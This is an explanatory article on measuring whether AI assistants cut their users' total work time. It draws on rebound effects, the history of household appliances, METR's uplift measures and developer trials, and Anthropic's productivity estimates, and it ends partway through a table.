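# Measuring whether AI assistants reduce their users' total work

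## Why faster tasks may not mean less work

An AI assistant is a system that a person uses to do part of their work, such as a chatbot, an office copilot that drafts messages and documents, a coding agent that writes software, or a medical scribe that turns a consultation into a clinical note. The natural way to judge an assistant is by time per task, which is the time the person spends finishing one task, including prompting, checking and correcting. People also care about their total work time, which is the time they spend on all tasks in a day or a week. An assistant can cut time per task substantially while leaving total work time unchanged or even raising it.

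For example, an analyst at a housing charity might write 20 short reports in a 40-hour week. If an AI assistant cuts the time per report from an hour to half an hour, including checking, the analyst saves ten hours a week on reports. Timing the reports would not show whether the analyst's week got shorter, though. The analyst may go home ten hours earlier, but may equally well write more reports or start a tenant survey that nobody had time for, and finish the week as late and as tired as before.

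The arithmetic behind this is simple. Total work time is the number of tasks multiplied by the time per task, added up over every kind of task:

total work time = (n₁ × t₁) + (n₂ × t₂) + (n₃ × t₃) + …

Here n₁ is the number of reports in a week and t₁ the time each one takes, n₂ and t₂ are the same for meetings, and so on. The assistant directly changes the t's. The n's depend on decisions by the analyst, their manager and whoever asks for the reports, all of whom can see that reports now take less time. Measuring only the t's is therefore not enough to calculate total work. Nor is it enough to determine uplift, the factor by which the assistant raises a person's productivity, because uplift depends on which tasks one includes.

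### Where a saved hour can go

An hour that the assistant frees on Tuesday morning has to go somewhere, and there are five main places.

- The analyst can work shorter hours. Only here does the working week itself get shorter.
- It can turn into slack at work: longer breaks, a slower pace, some waiting about. Payroll records show no change, although the analyst's workload (total work time together with the mental effort it takes) has gone down.
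- It can go into more of the same task, here a twenty-first report and a twenty-second.
- It can go into new tasks, which the analyst would not have attempted at the old price in time or could not have done at all.
- It can go into work for others, as when the analyst takes over charts that a designer used to make. The analyst's week stays full while the designer's may get lighter.

Task expansion means doing more tasks, or new kinds of task, because the assistant has made them quicker or easier. Employers often hope for this, and analysts sometimes do too, so it doesn't show that the assistant has failed. But claims about output and rest need separate evidence. Most saved hours will also be split among several of these uses, so researchers need to measure how much of the saving remains as a reduction in total work.

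### The rebound effect

That measure comes from the economics of fuel. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that England burned much more coal after James Watt improved the steam engine, although the improved engines needed less coal for the same work. He concluded that nobody should count on efficiency to save fuel. In 1980 Daniel Khazzoom drew energy economists' attention to a narrower version of the argument. A car that burns less petrol per mile makes driving cheaper, so its owner drives further and loses part of the fuel saving. Len Brookes defended the larger claim about whole economies. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007) assessed the evidence on both claims for the UK Energy Research Centre, drawing on more than 500 studies and reports.

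Sorrell expresses the rebound as a percentage of the saving that engineers would expect. The same definition works for time:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving is the time the user would save by doing only the old tasks at the new speed. For the analyst, that is half an hour on each of 20 reports, or 10 hours a week. The actual saving depends on how many reports the analyst then writes.

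| Reports a week | Hours on reports | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 hours | 0 percent |
| 32 | 16 | 4 hours | 60 percent |
| 40 | 20 | none | 100 percent |
| 50 | 25 | minus 5 hours | 150 percent |

Each report takes half an hour in every row, so a study that timed single reports would get the same result for all four. In the last row, the rebound exceeds 100 percent and consumption goes up, which energy economists call backfire.

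The gap between the expected and the actual saving is the time that the additional tasks take at the new speed, so the rebound equals the time spent on added work divided by the expected saving. This version of the definition also covers new kinds of task. If the analyst still writes 20 reports but spends 8 hours a week on the tenant survey, the rebound is 8 divided by 10, or 80 percent.

How far the number of tasks rises depends on its elasticity with respect to time per task. An elasticity is the ratio between two percentage changes. Economists mostly use it for the response of demand to price, and here time per task plays the part of the price. Let n be the number of reports, t the time per report, and H = n × t the total hours on reports, where n itself depends on t. The product rule of calculus gives

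dH/dt = n + t × (dn/dt) = n × (1 − e), where e = −(t/n) × (dn/dt).

The quantity e is the elasticity, with a minus sign to make it positive because n rises when t falls. If e is below 1, the bracket is positive and H moves in the same direction as t, so faster reports mean fewer hours. If e equals 1, H does not change. If e is above 1, the bracket is negative and faster reports mean more hours. When e is constant, H is proportional to t raised to the power 1 − e, and these results hold for a change in t of any size. In the analyst's case, the elasticity is about 0.68 for 32 reports, exactly 1 for 40, and about 1.32 for 50.

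The rule covers only one kind of task at a time, a limit that matters a good deal for AI. A task the user never did before has no elasticity, because its count starts at zero. The tenant survey could still take up all the time saved by an analyst whose elasticity for reports is 0.2. Elasticity can show whether hours on reports fall, but finding out whether total hours fall requires measuring the whole week.

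Research on fuel use gives some idea of what makes an elasticity high or low. For home heating, home cooling and private cars in rich countries, Sorrell puts the direct rebound below 30 percent, and perhaps nearer 10 percent for transport. He expects it to shrink as demand saturates, because people only want their houses so warm, and to be small where energy makes up little of the total cost of a service. Both points apply fairly well to working time. A board that reads 20 reports a week may have no use for 40. And if an assignment takes one hour of writing and six hours of interviews, halving the writing time saves only half an hour out of seven, so few people will commission more assignments as a result.

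Rebound can also be indirect. A driver who saves money on petrol may spend it on a flight, and the energy used by the flight should be counted too. Sorrell found only a few modelling studies of economy-wide rebound and had little confidence in their numbers, but several suggest that it may often exceed 50 percent. He does not accept that backfire is inevitable, but thinks it more likely for technologies that spread into every kind of production, such as the steam engine, than for dedicated ones such as thermal insulation. An assistant used for hundreds of different tasks is more like the steam engine than insulation. This is a reason to measure the rebound, but we can infer very little about its size from the comparison.

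The long dispute over fuel arose partly because people used one name for different measurements. Sorrell insists that a rebound figure needs a time frame and a boundary. The analyst's case needs both too. In the first month the analyst may well leave early, because nobody else has noticed the change, but by the following spring the manager may have ordered twice as many reports. A figure for the analyst alone will also differ from one for the team if colleagues have to read the additional reports. Sorrell quotes a remark by Fatih Birol and Jan Horst Keppler that the engineer takes the set of activities as given, whereas the economist expects people to rearrange everything once one price changes. Studies that time single tasks rest on the engineer's assumption, which usually goes unstated.

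### What household appliances did to housework

The oldest evidence about time, as opposed to fuel, comes from housework. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and gas stoves clearly made particular chores faster, but researchers have argued for half a century over whether they reduced the total time spent on housework.

Joann Vanek began this argument in 1974 with *Time Spent in Housework*, published in Scientific American. She compared studies in which people reported how they spent their time, a method economists have since used to study AI. Employed women did less housework than their mothers and grandmothers had done 50 years earlier, but women without paid jobs spent "just as much time" on it, even though nearly every domestic appliance on sale in 1974 had reached American homes during those 50 years.

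The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan offered an explanation in her book *More Work for Mother* (1983) and again in an Invention & Technology article, *Less Work For Mother?*. The average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week in the early twentieth century and still did half a century later, though women with full-time jobs had cut this to about 35 hours. Cowan's account of where the savings went closely matches the analyst's options.

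Laundry is an example of people doing more of the same task. Families began to change both sheets every week, teenagers put on clean underwear every day, and men gave up detachable collars, so the whole shirt had to be washed. By the 1980s the average housewife washed roughly ten times the weight of laundry that her mother had. Housewives' weekly laundry time rose from 5.8 hours in 1925 to 6.2 hours in 1964. Because the weights and hours refer to different years, the rebound can only be estimated roughly, but it hardly depends on the exact weight. If the 1964 wash weighed ten times as much as the 1925 wash, the old load would have taken about 37 minutes with the new equipment. The expected saving was then 5.2 hours, but laundry time rose by 0.4 hours, so the rebound was 108 percent. At five times the weight, it would be 109 percent.

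Cars created new work for the housewife. Grocers, bakers and doctors stopped coming to the house once their customers could drive, so she made the trips instead. Cowan cites a 1974 estimate that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. Housewives also took over work that others had been paid to do. The number of servants per thousand Americans fell from 98.9 in 1900 to 58.0 in 1920, just as the vacuum cleaner arrived, and the washing machine replaced both the laundress and the commercial laundry. This complicates the 108 percent figure, because some of the added washing was laundry the family had always had but someone else had washed. Counting the laundress's hours might well show a real saving.

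Cowan also separates time from effort. Household chores such as washing sheets became less exhausting, and she thinks this relief from heavy labour helped so many married women take paid jobs while still running a home. She writes, "Drudgery had disappeared, but the laundry hadn't." One group of inventions did remove work outright. Vaccines and antibiotics ended weeks of nursing at the bedside by making illnesses rarer and shorter, and this work did not rebound because parents had no wish for more of it. The rebound is small when users don't want more of a task.

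Other researchers rejected the finding itself. In *Historical Changes in the Household Division of Labor* (1988), the sociologist Jonathan Gershuny and his colleague John Robinson used three surveys from the United States (1965, 1975 and 1985) and three from Britain (1961, 1974 and 1984). After allowing for women's increased employment and smaller families, they found that women did substantially less housework in the 1980s than in the 1960s, and men did a little more. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework Now Takes Much Less Time*, tracked housework among rural American women over 85 years and found a continuing decline in cooking and cleaning, partly offset by more childcare and shopping. They attribute most of the change to how women behaved, and in part to labour-saving technology, rather than to family size or paid work.

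In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey linked the old diaries, which covered only particular segments of the population, to modern surveys. She estimates that women of prime working age did about six fewer hours of unpaid household work a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Prime-age men did about 13 more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900. The average for the whole population rose slightly.

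These figures resolve much of the dispute. Vanek studied decades when housework declined only a little, and the constant hours she found were those of women without paid jobs. Gershuny and Robinson studied the decades when it declined steeply. The rest of the dispute comes from whether one averages over women or over everyone, because housework shrank for the average woman but not for the average person. *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2009), which covers more than housework, similarly estimates that Americans gained only four or five hours of leisure a week over a century, and that working hours at prime age barely changed because women's hours rose as men's fell. None of these studies gives a rebound percentage for housework as a whole, since nobody measured how long the chores of 1900 would have taken with the machines of 1965.

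The earlier studies also lacked data on which households owned which appliances, so they used the passage of time as a proxy for the spread of appliances. This weakness is directly relevant to AI. *Appliances and Their Impact* (Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, 2004) used a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both how people spent their time and which appliances they had. Owning the appliances was rarely associated with less unpaid work for women, and was sometimes associated with more.

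Gershuny replied the same year in *Domestic Equipment Does Not Increase Domestic Work* (2004), objecting that a difference between owners and non-owners at one moment does not show that anybody's behaviour changed. A family that cooks large meals every night has more reason to buy a dishwasher, and it will spend longer in the kitchen than its neighbours with or without one. Statisticians call such unrecorded differences between groups unmeasured heterogeneity. The objection is sound, but it does not show that the appliances saved time. The same problem arises if the charity compares analysts who took up the assistant with analysts who did not, since the busiest people may be the first to try it.

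### The basic tools of comparison

Nearly every study of AI assistants and working time uses at least one of a few standard methods for dealing with this difficulty.

A randomised trial assigns the assistant by chance. If the charity draws lots to give it to 100 of its 200 analysts, the two groups will differ at the start only by luck, with about as many busy people and about as many enthusiasts in each. If their weekly hours later differ by more than luck can explain, the assistant caused the difference.

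The control group is the people who work without the assistant while others use it. Their hours show how much the users would otherwise have worked. If everyone works fewer hours in August because the tenants are on holiday, the control group's hours fall too, so researchers won't mistake the drop for an effect of the assistant.

A confidence interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. Researchers usually compute it so that, over many repeated trials, 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true effect. If the interval runs from three hours saved per week to one hour added, the assistant could be reducing work or increasing it, so the result does not prove that the assistant makes no difference. The interval is narrower when a trial includes more people or when their hours vary less.

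The intent-to-treat estimate is the average effect of being given access to the assistant, whether or not the person used it. If 60 of the 100 lottery winners use it and save two hours a week each, while the other 40 ignore it, the estimate is 1.2 hours a week. Including the 40 non-users lowers the estimate but preserves the random assignment. Comparing only the 60 users with the control group would bring back the differences between enthusiasts and other people. An employer also needs the intent-to-treat estimate to decide whether to buy access for everyone.

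When the assistant was not assigned at random, researchers can use difference-in-differences. They take the change over time in a group that received the assistant and subtract the change over the same period in a group that did not. If weekly hours fell from 42 to 40 in an office with the assistant and from 41 to 40.5 in one without it, the estimated saving is 1.5 hours a week. The subtraction removes any fixed differences between the offices, including unmeasured ones, but it assumes that hours in both would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. That assumption would fail if an office asked for the assistant because it expected a surge in work.

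## Choosing what to measure: old tasks, new tasks, value or hours

Each of these methods compares people who have the assistant with people who do not, so researchers have to decide what to measure. For AI, they usually choose a productivity figure. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pointed out that this can mean three different quantities, which may differ widely for the same person in the same week. None of the three measures working hours.

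METR's definitions use two lists of tasks. The old tasks are what a person would do in a typical day if AI were not available. The new tasks are what the same person chooses to do when AI is available, including any that do not involve AI.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
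- Uplift in value is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they would produce in the same time without it, when they choose their tasks freely in both cases.

Value here means whatever the person making the choice wants more of, such as profit, published papers or personal satisfaction. Under some simplifying assumptions, uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks and at most as large as uplift on new tasks.

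### An engineer's eight-hour day

METR's example is a software engineer who spends four hours on documents and four on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. AI halves the time each pull request takes but doesn't speed up work on documents, and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work.

| | Hours each, without AI | Number done | Hours each, with AI | Number done |
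|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 4 | ½ | 8 |

The old tasks took 8 hours and would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, a gain of 33 percent. The new tasks take 8 hours and would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, a gain of 50 percent. Uplift in value depends on how much the engineer cares about each kind of work. METR defines value as the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so the engineer needs some of both. The old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new day √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of about 41 percent.

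The value figure falls between the other two because the engineer was free to choose a different mix of tasks. With AI, the old tasks take six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of each and produce a third more value. The engineer prefers a day with more pull requests, so that day must be worth at least as much, and value must have risen by at least 33 percent. Without AI, the new tasks would take 12 hours, so the engineer could have done only two thirds of them in an eight-hour day. The engineer chose four of each instead, so the old day was worth at least two thirds of the new one, and value has risen by at most 50 percent.

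The more AI changes the relative time that tasks take, the wider the gap between the limits. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. The engineer still spends four hours a day on each kind of task, and goes from 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to 4 of each. The gain can be correctly measured in three ways. The old tasks would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a gain of 67 percent. The new tasks would have taken 24 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 200 percent. Value rises from √3.2 to √16, a gain of 124 percent.

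The engineer works eight hours a day throughout. On the old tasks, AI could have saved two hours a day in the first example and 3.2 in the second, and the rebound is 100 percent in both. This follows from the model's assumptions. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the technical note behind METR's argument, assumes that a person has a fixed amount of time and wants to do more of every task, and so always uses all the time available. Any uplift, including one of 200 percent, is therefore compatible with no reduction in work.

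Cunningham and Whitfill also describe a version in which the person can keep some of the time as leisure. They measure value in hours of leisure, and show that the gain from a faster task lies between the time saved per task multiplied by the old number of tasks and the same saving multiplied by the new number. The housing analyst's reports now take half an hour instead of an hour. If the analyst goes from 20 reports a week to 32, the gain is worth between 10 and 16 hours of leisure, or about 12.4 if the elasticity is constant, while hours on reports fall by only 4. If the analyst goes to 50 reports, hours on reports rise by 5, but the gain by the analyst's own standards is larger, at about 15.5 hours of leisure.

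That conclusion holds only if the analyst chooses to do the additional 30 reports. If a manager orders them, the analyst still works the five hours but may gain nothing, and a study that measures value to the manager will show a success.

### The link to price indices

Economists met this problem long ago when measuring the cost of living. Suppose beef gets more expensive and chicken does not. A Laspeyres index measures how much more last year's shopping basket costs at this year's prices. It overstates the harm, because households can switch to chicken. A Paasche index compares the cost of this year's basket at the two sets of prices, and it understates the harm. The true index is the change in the money a household needs to live equally well. It lies between the other two, a result METR traces to a 1924 paper by the economist A. A. Konüs.

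For uplift, the time a task takes corresponds to its price, and the working day corresponds to the household's income. Uplift on old tasks is an inverted Laspeyres index (8 ÷ 6 instead of 6 ÷ 8), and uplift on new tasks is an inverted Paasche index. The ordering depends on the condition that a person with more time would do more of every task in the same proportions. Real jobs often break this condition, since an engineer with twice as many hours is unlikely to write twice as many documents. Without it, there are two versions of uplift in value, one for reaching the old level of value and one for reaching the new level. Uplift on old tasks is a lower limit for the first, and uplift on new tasks is an upper limit for the second.

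### When the ordering fails

METR lists several practical reasons why the order of the three measures might reverse. The most troublesome is that people allocate their time according to how much they think AI speeds them up. Suppose the engineer in the first example is impressed by AI's fluent drafts and moves two hours from pull requests to documents, although each document still takes a full hour because the drafts need checking. The engineer now completes 6 documents and 4 pull requests a day. Uplift on old tasks is still 33 percent, but uplift on new tasks is 10 ÷ 8, or 25 percent, and value rises by only 22 percent. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In METR's early trial with software developers, participants overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

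People may also spend time on a task today to be faster at it next year. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), which describes how people use the company's Claude models, found that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to succeed at them. It may be sensible for a new user to work more slowly for a month while learning, but a study that covers only that month will record the slowdown as a loss.

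A third difficulty is that there is no agreed way to divide work into tasks. Suppose the analyst's report used to take an hour, and now takes half an hour plus ten minutes for charts that earlier reports did not have. Researchers will find that AI speeds up reports by a factor of 1.5 if they count the charts as part of the report, and by a factor of 2 if they count them as a new task. They should therefore write down what each task includes before workers start using the assistant, when nobody knows which definition will make it look better. Employers' incentives can also distort the choice of tasks, because a worker whose manager counts pull requests has a reason to produce them regardless of their value.

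### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time it appears to save. *Formal Uplift*, by Cunningham and Whitfill, gives an example from one of the two, who started building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once it could produce a working app from a single request. Months of work now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But the same person had built almost no personal software before, and Cunningham and Whitfill take this as evidence that such apps were worth little compared with the time they used to take.

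In an example from METR's survey of technical workers, an academic uses AI to make a small website in four hours of a 40-hour week. Without AI, the website would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, and the other 36 hours of work would have taken the same time. The whole week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 156 / 40 = 3.9. Uplift on old tasks is 1, because AI did not speed up anything the academic used to do.

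The academic did not make the website when it would have taken three weeks, so it was worth less than three weeks of ordinary work. The academic makes it now that it takes four hours, so it seems to be worth more than that. Narrowing this very wide range requires asking the academic, or somebody who uses the website, what it is for. The answer matters less for the academic's workload. If the four hours came out of an evening instead of other work, AI has lengthened the academic's week.

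Studies of AI usage records are especially likely to include Cadillac tasks, because the records cover only work for which people chose AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of work. The ratio of this estimate to the time the staff actually spent ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 depending on the person, which METR treats as a loose upper limit on the true uplift. One colleague, asked about eight pull requests, said they would have done only four and a half of them without AI. The rest accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated time for all eight without AI.

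Anthropic (2025) surveyed a larger group, 132 of its engineers and researchers, with similar results. They estimated that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Some of that was useful testing and documentation, and some was what the company called nice-to-have tools. Not all of it counts as Cadillac work, since a new task can also be valuable.

### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

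The choice of tasks affects national forecasts too. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sampled 100,000 conversations from the company's public chat service. It used Claude to estimate how long a competent professional would need for the work in each conversation without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with Claude's help. By these estimates, the work would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude's help saved about 80 percent of the time.

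To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the economists matched the conversations to O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They then applied Hulten's theorem, a standard rule for adding up efficiency gains, by multiplying the logarithm of each task's speed-up by the task's share of total wages. In METR's summary, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11 percent of wages, and 0.11 × ln 5 is about 0.177, a gain of roughly 17 percent. Spread over the ten years that Anthropic assumes AI will take to reach every workplace, the estimated gain adds 1.8 percent to labour productivity each year.

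Cunningham and Whitfill explain that using the theorem in this way means assuming that people do 1 percent more of a task when it takes 1 percent less time, which is an elasticity of 1. Anyone who uses the 17 percent figure has therefore already assumed that people will turn all of the saved time into more output, and cannot use it as evidence about whether they will work less.

METR thinks Anthropic's figure is probably too high, although O*NET lists tasks that people did before AI, which might suggest a cautious estimate like uplift on old tasks. The problem is that each O*NET task is a broad category. One of them covers invoices, reports, memos, letters and other documents. A secretary might once have spent ten hours a week in that category, all on invoices that needed phone calls, and now spend eight hours on invoices and two on memos that Claude drafts from source material. The memos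 would have taken ten hours by hand, so every conversation in the sample shows a fivefold speed-up, but the category still takes ten hours a week. Anthropic's method would apply the fivefold speed-up to the whole category, although the secretary's old work is no faster and the memos may be worth little more than the invoices they replaced. METR argues that with enough of this shifting, any speed-up in the conversations, however large, could come with almost no gain in value.

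Anthropic's economists also acknowledged that they could not see the time users spent checking and correcting the work after the conversation ended. They noted that randomised trials had typically found smaller savings, from 14 to 56 percent, and in one case a loss. When they tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known durations, the estimates ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers' forecasts did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), but Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

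In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated the calculation on a million conversations and on a million records from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Both samples again gave 1.8 percentage points a year. The economists then reduced each speed-up to allow for tasks that Claude fails to complete, and varied how easily workers can replace one task with another.

| Assumption | Additional US productivity growth, percentage points a year |
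|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Tasks cannot easily replace each other | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both of these changes | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Tasks replace each other easily | 2.2 to 2.6 |

Tasks in teaching cannot easily replace each other, since a teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same time in the classroom. The results vary widely, and METR's objection applies to all of them, because the new calculation still uses one speed-up for everything in an O*NET category. The conversations also date from November 2025, before the release of much stronger models. Anthropic has since turned to other kinds of evidence. In its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), 86 percent of about 9,700 Claude users reported gains in speed and 82 percent reported gains in the scope of their work. Wider scope is consistent with people taking on new tasks,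 but the answers do not show how long those tasks take.

### Asking people about speed and value

Researchers interested in value can ask about it directly. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. To measure speed, it asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI.

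The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2 times. In theory, speed gains should be larger than value gains if people have moved towards tasks that AI does quickly, though METR had expected an even larger gap. Respondents also thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, and expected this to rise to 2.5 by March 2027.

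METR doubts that the gains are as large as people think. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Seven people answered "ten times or more" to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The questions about months and about the fraction of value should also have given roughly matching results, but they did not. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual experiences or opinions. The difference between the speed and value estimates is probably more reliable than either estimate, because an optimist is likely to exaggerate both.

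### Measuring hours and effort directly

None of the survey's key questions was about the length of the working week, and Anthropic's experience with its own staff shows why that needs a separate measure. In the 2025 staff survey, people reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of work and producing considerably more. Anthropic could not tell whether they had put the saved time into further engineering, checking Claude's output or life outside work. By October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Yet even for non-technical staff, reading everything that their AI agents produced would have taken half the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that the median Anthropic employee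 spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. The meetings may have replaced other work, or increased for reasons unrelated to AI, so the figure does not establish that anybody worked longer. Establishing that would require a record of total hours and a comparison group.

Effort also needs its own measure, usually a rating on a standard scale, because eight hours of supervising agents may be more or less tiring than eight hours of writing code. The table lists the measure for each question and the result for METR's first engineer.

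| Question | Measure | What to record | Result for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it save time on my present job? | Uplift on old tasks | Time for a list of tasks fixed in advance, with and without the assistant | 33 percent |
| How much longer would my new mix of work take without it? | Uplift on new tasks | Time for the tasks people choose once they have the assistant, with and without it | 50 percent |
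| Is more of value produced? | Uplift in value | An outcome the organisation already cares about, or the two uplifts above as rough limits | About 41 percent |
| Do people work less? | Total work time | All hours worked in a day or week, by people with and without access | No: 8 hours before and after |
| Is the work less tiring? | Mental effort | Ratings of effort, alongside the hours | Unknown |

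## Comparing tasks done with and without the assistant

To measure uplift on old tasks, researchers have to time a fixed list of tasks with and without the assistant. They can't time one person doing the same task both ways, because people write the same report faster the second time. A task-level trial avoids this problem by randomly deciding, for each task on the list, whether the person may use the assistant. In early 2025 METR ran the best-known trial of this kind, with software developers, and found that AI made them slower. METR began a larger follow-up that August, but six months later its researchers warned against relying on the follow-up's results.

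### How a task-level trial works

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's procedure in enough detail for others to copy it.

1. The developer lists real tasks that they already want to do on their own project, such as fixing a bug. METR asked for at least ten tasks and about 20 hours of work, and told developers to split long jobs into pieces of two hours or less where they could.
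2. The developer forecasts how long each task will take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss puts each task into one of two groups. In one group the developer may use any AI tool, or none if they prefer. In the other they may not use generative AI.
4. The developer does the tasks in any order, records their screen, and notes the time they actively spend on each one, including corrections after a colleague's review.
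5. The researchers compare the times in the two groups.

The coin toss comes after the list and the forecasts, so it cannot influence which tasks the developer chooses or how hard the developer expects them to be.

This design gets precise results from few people. Some developers work much faster than others, which adds a lot of noise to a trial that gives AI to some people and withholds it from the rest. Here every developer works under both conditions, so a fast developer speeds up both groups of tasks. The forecasts deal with another source of noise, which is that some tasks are much bigger than others. METR's researchers fitted this equation:

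log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. A is 1 if AI was allowed by the coin flip and 0 if not, and ε is everything else that affects the time. β is the effect of AI, and e^β − 1 is that effect as a percentage change in time. For example, a β of 0.174 means 19 percent more time.

By chance, the coin flips allowed AI on slightly bigger tasks. The developers had expected these to take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the other tasks. Comparing the average times directly would have shown AI adding 34 percent to the time. After adjusting for the developers' forecasts, the increase was 19 percent.

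The result is an intent-to-treat estimate, applied to tasks instead of people. Developers used no AI on about 16 percent of the recorded tasks where they could have used it, but these tasks still count towards the AI group.

A trial like this measures time per task but cannot measure total work time. If the housing analyst tosses a coin for each report, she may write reports with and without the assistant in the same week, so the researchers cannot compare a week with the assistant to a week without it. METR's study also influenced how many hours developers worked, because METR paid them $150 an hour and planned to fund about 40 hours of work each.

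### The slowdown of early 2025

The 16 developers in the trial were experts on the software they worked on. On average they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting savings of 39 percent and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38 percent.

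The developers were wrong about the average effect but fairly good at judging one task against another. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The more time they expected AI to save on a task, the less it slowed them down, and it didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time. A developer's belief that AI helps more with one task than with another is therefore some evidence that it does, even if their estimate of the overall saving is unreliable.

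The screen recordings show some of the reasons. METR had people label 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time prompting, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and were idle slightly more. Checking and cleaning up the output took about 9 percent of their time, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions.

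Developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down and they were free not to use it. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism partly explains this. Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, others noticed no difference, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the study. If AI did make the work easier, a developer's workload could have fallen even though each task took longer.

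Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that tasks grew when developers used AI. A developer asked to fix a bug might, with AI, also add more tests or tidy up the surrounding code. Developers wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour on tasks with AI, although a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that the finished tasks of ten of the developers had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines with AI. Neither figure measures whether the extra code was useful, since AI may use more lines for the same function. The developers who said that AI had widened the scope of their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against this explanation.

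The result comes from experts working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025, which much stronger models have since replaced. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The study still shows that people can work with AI for weeks and not be able to tell that it slowed them down.

In an early sign of trouble, one developer told METR after the study that they would probably not take part again, because they did not want to do without AI on half of their work.

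### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

In August 2025 METR started again with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95 percent confidence interval |
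|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers, early 2025 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| 10 returning developers, follow-up | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| 47 new developers, follow-up | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

Both follow-up intervals include zero. Six of the original developers did not return, and those who did worked on different tasks, so the change from a slowdown to a gain of similar size in the top two rows may not be due to better tools.

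METR thought the figures were unreliable mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, although it thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more.

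A small example shows how much held-back tasks can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves 10 percent of the time on six of them and 75 percent on the other four. The developer can submit all ten or leave out some of those four.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 25.6 | 36 percent |
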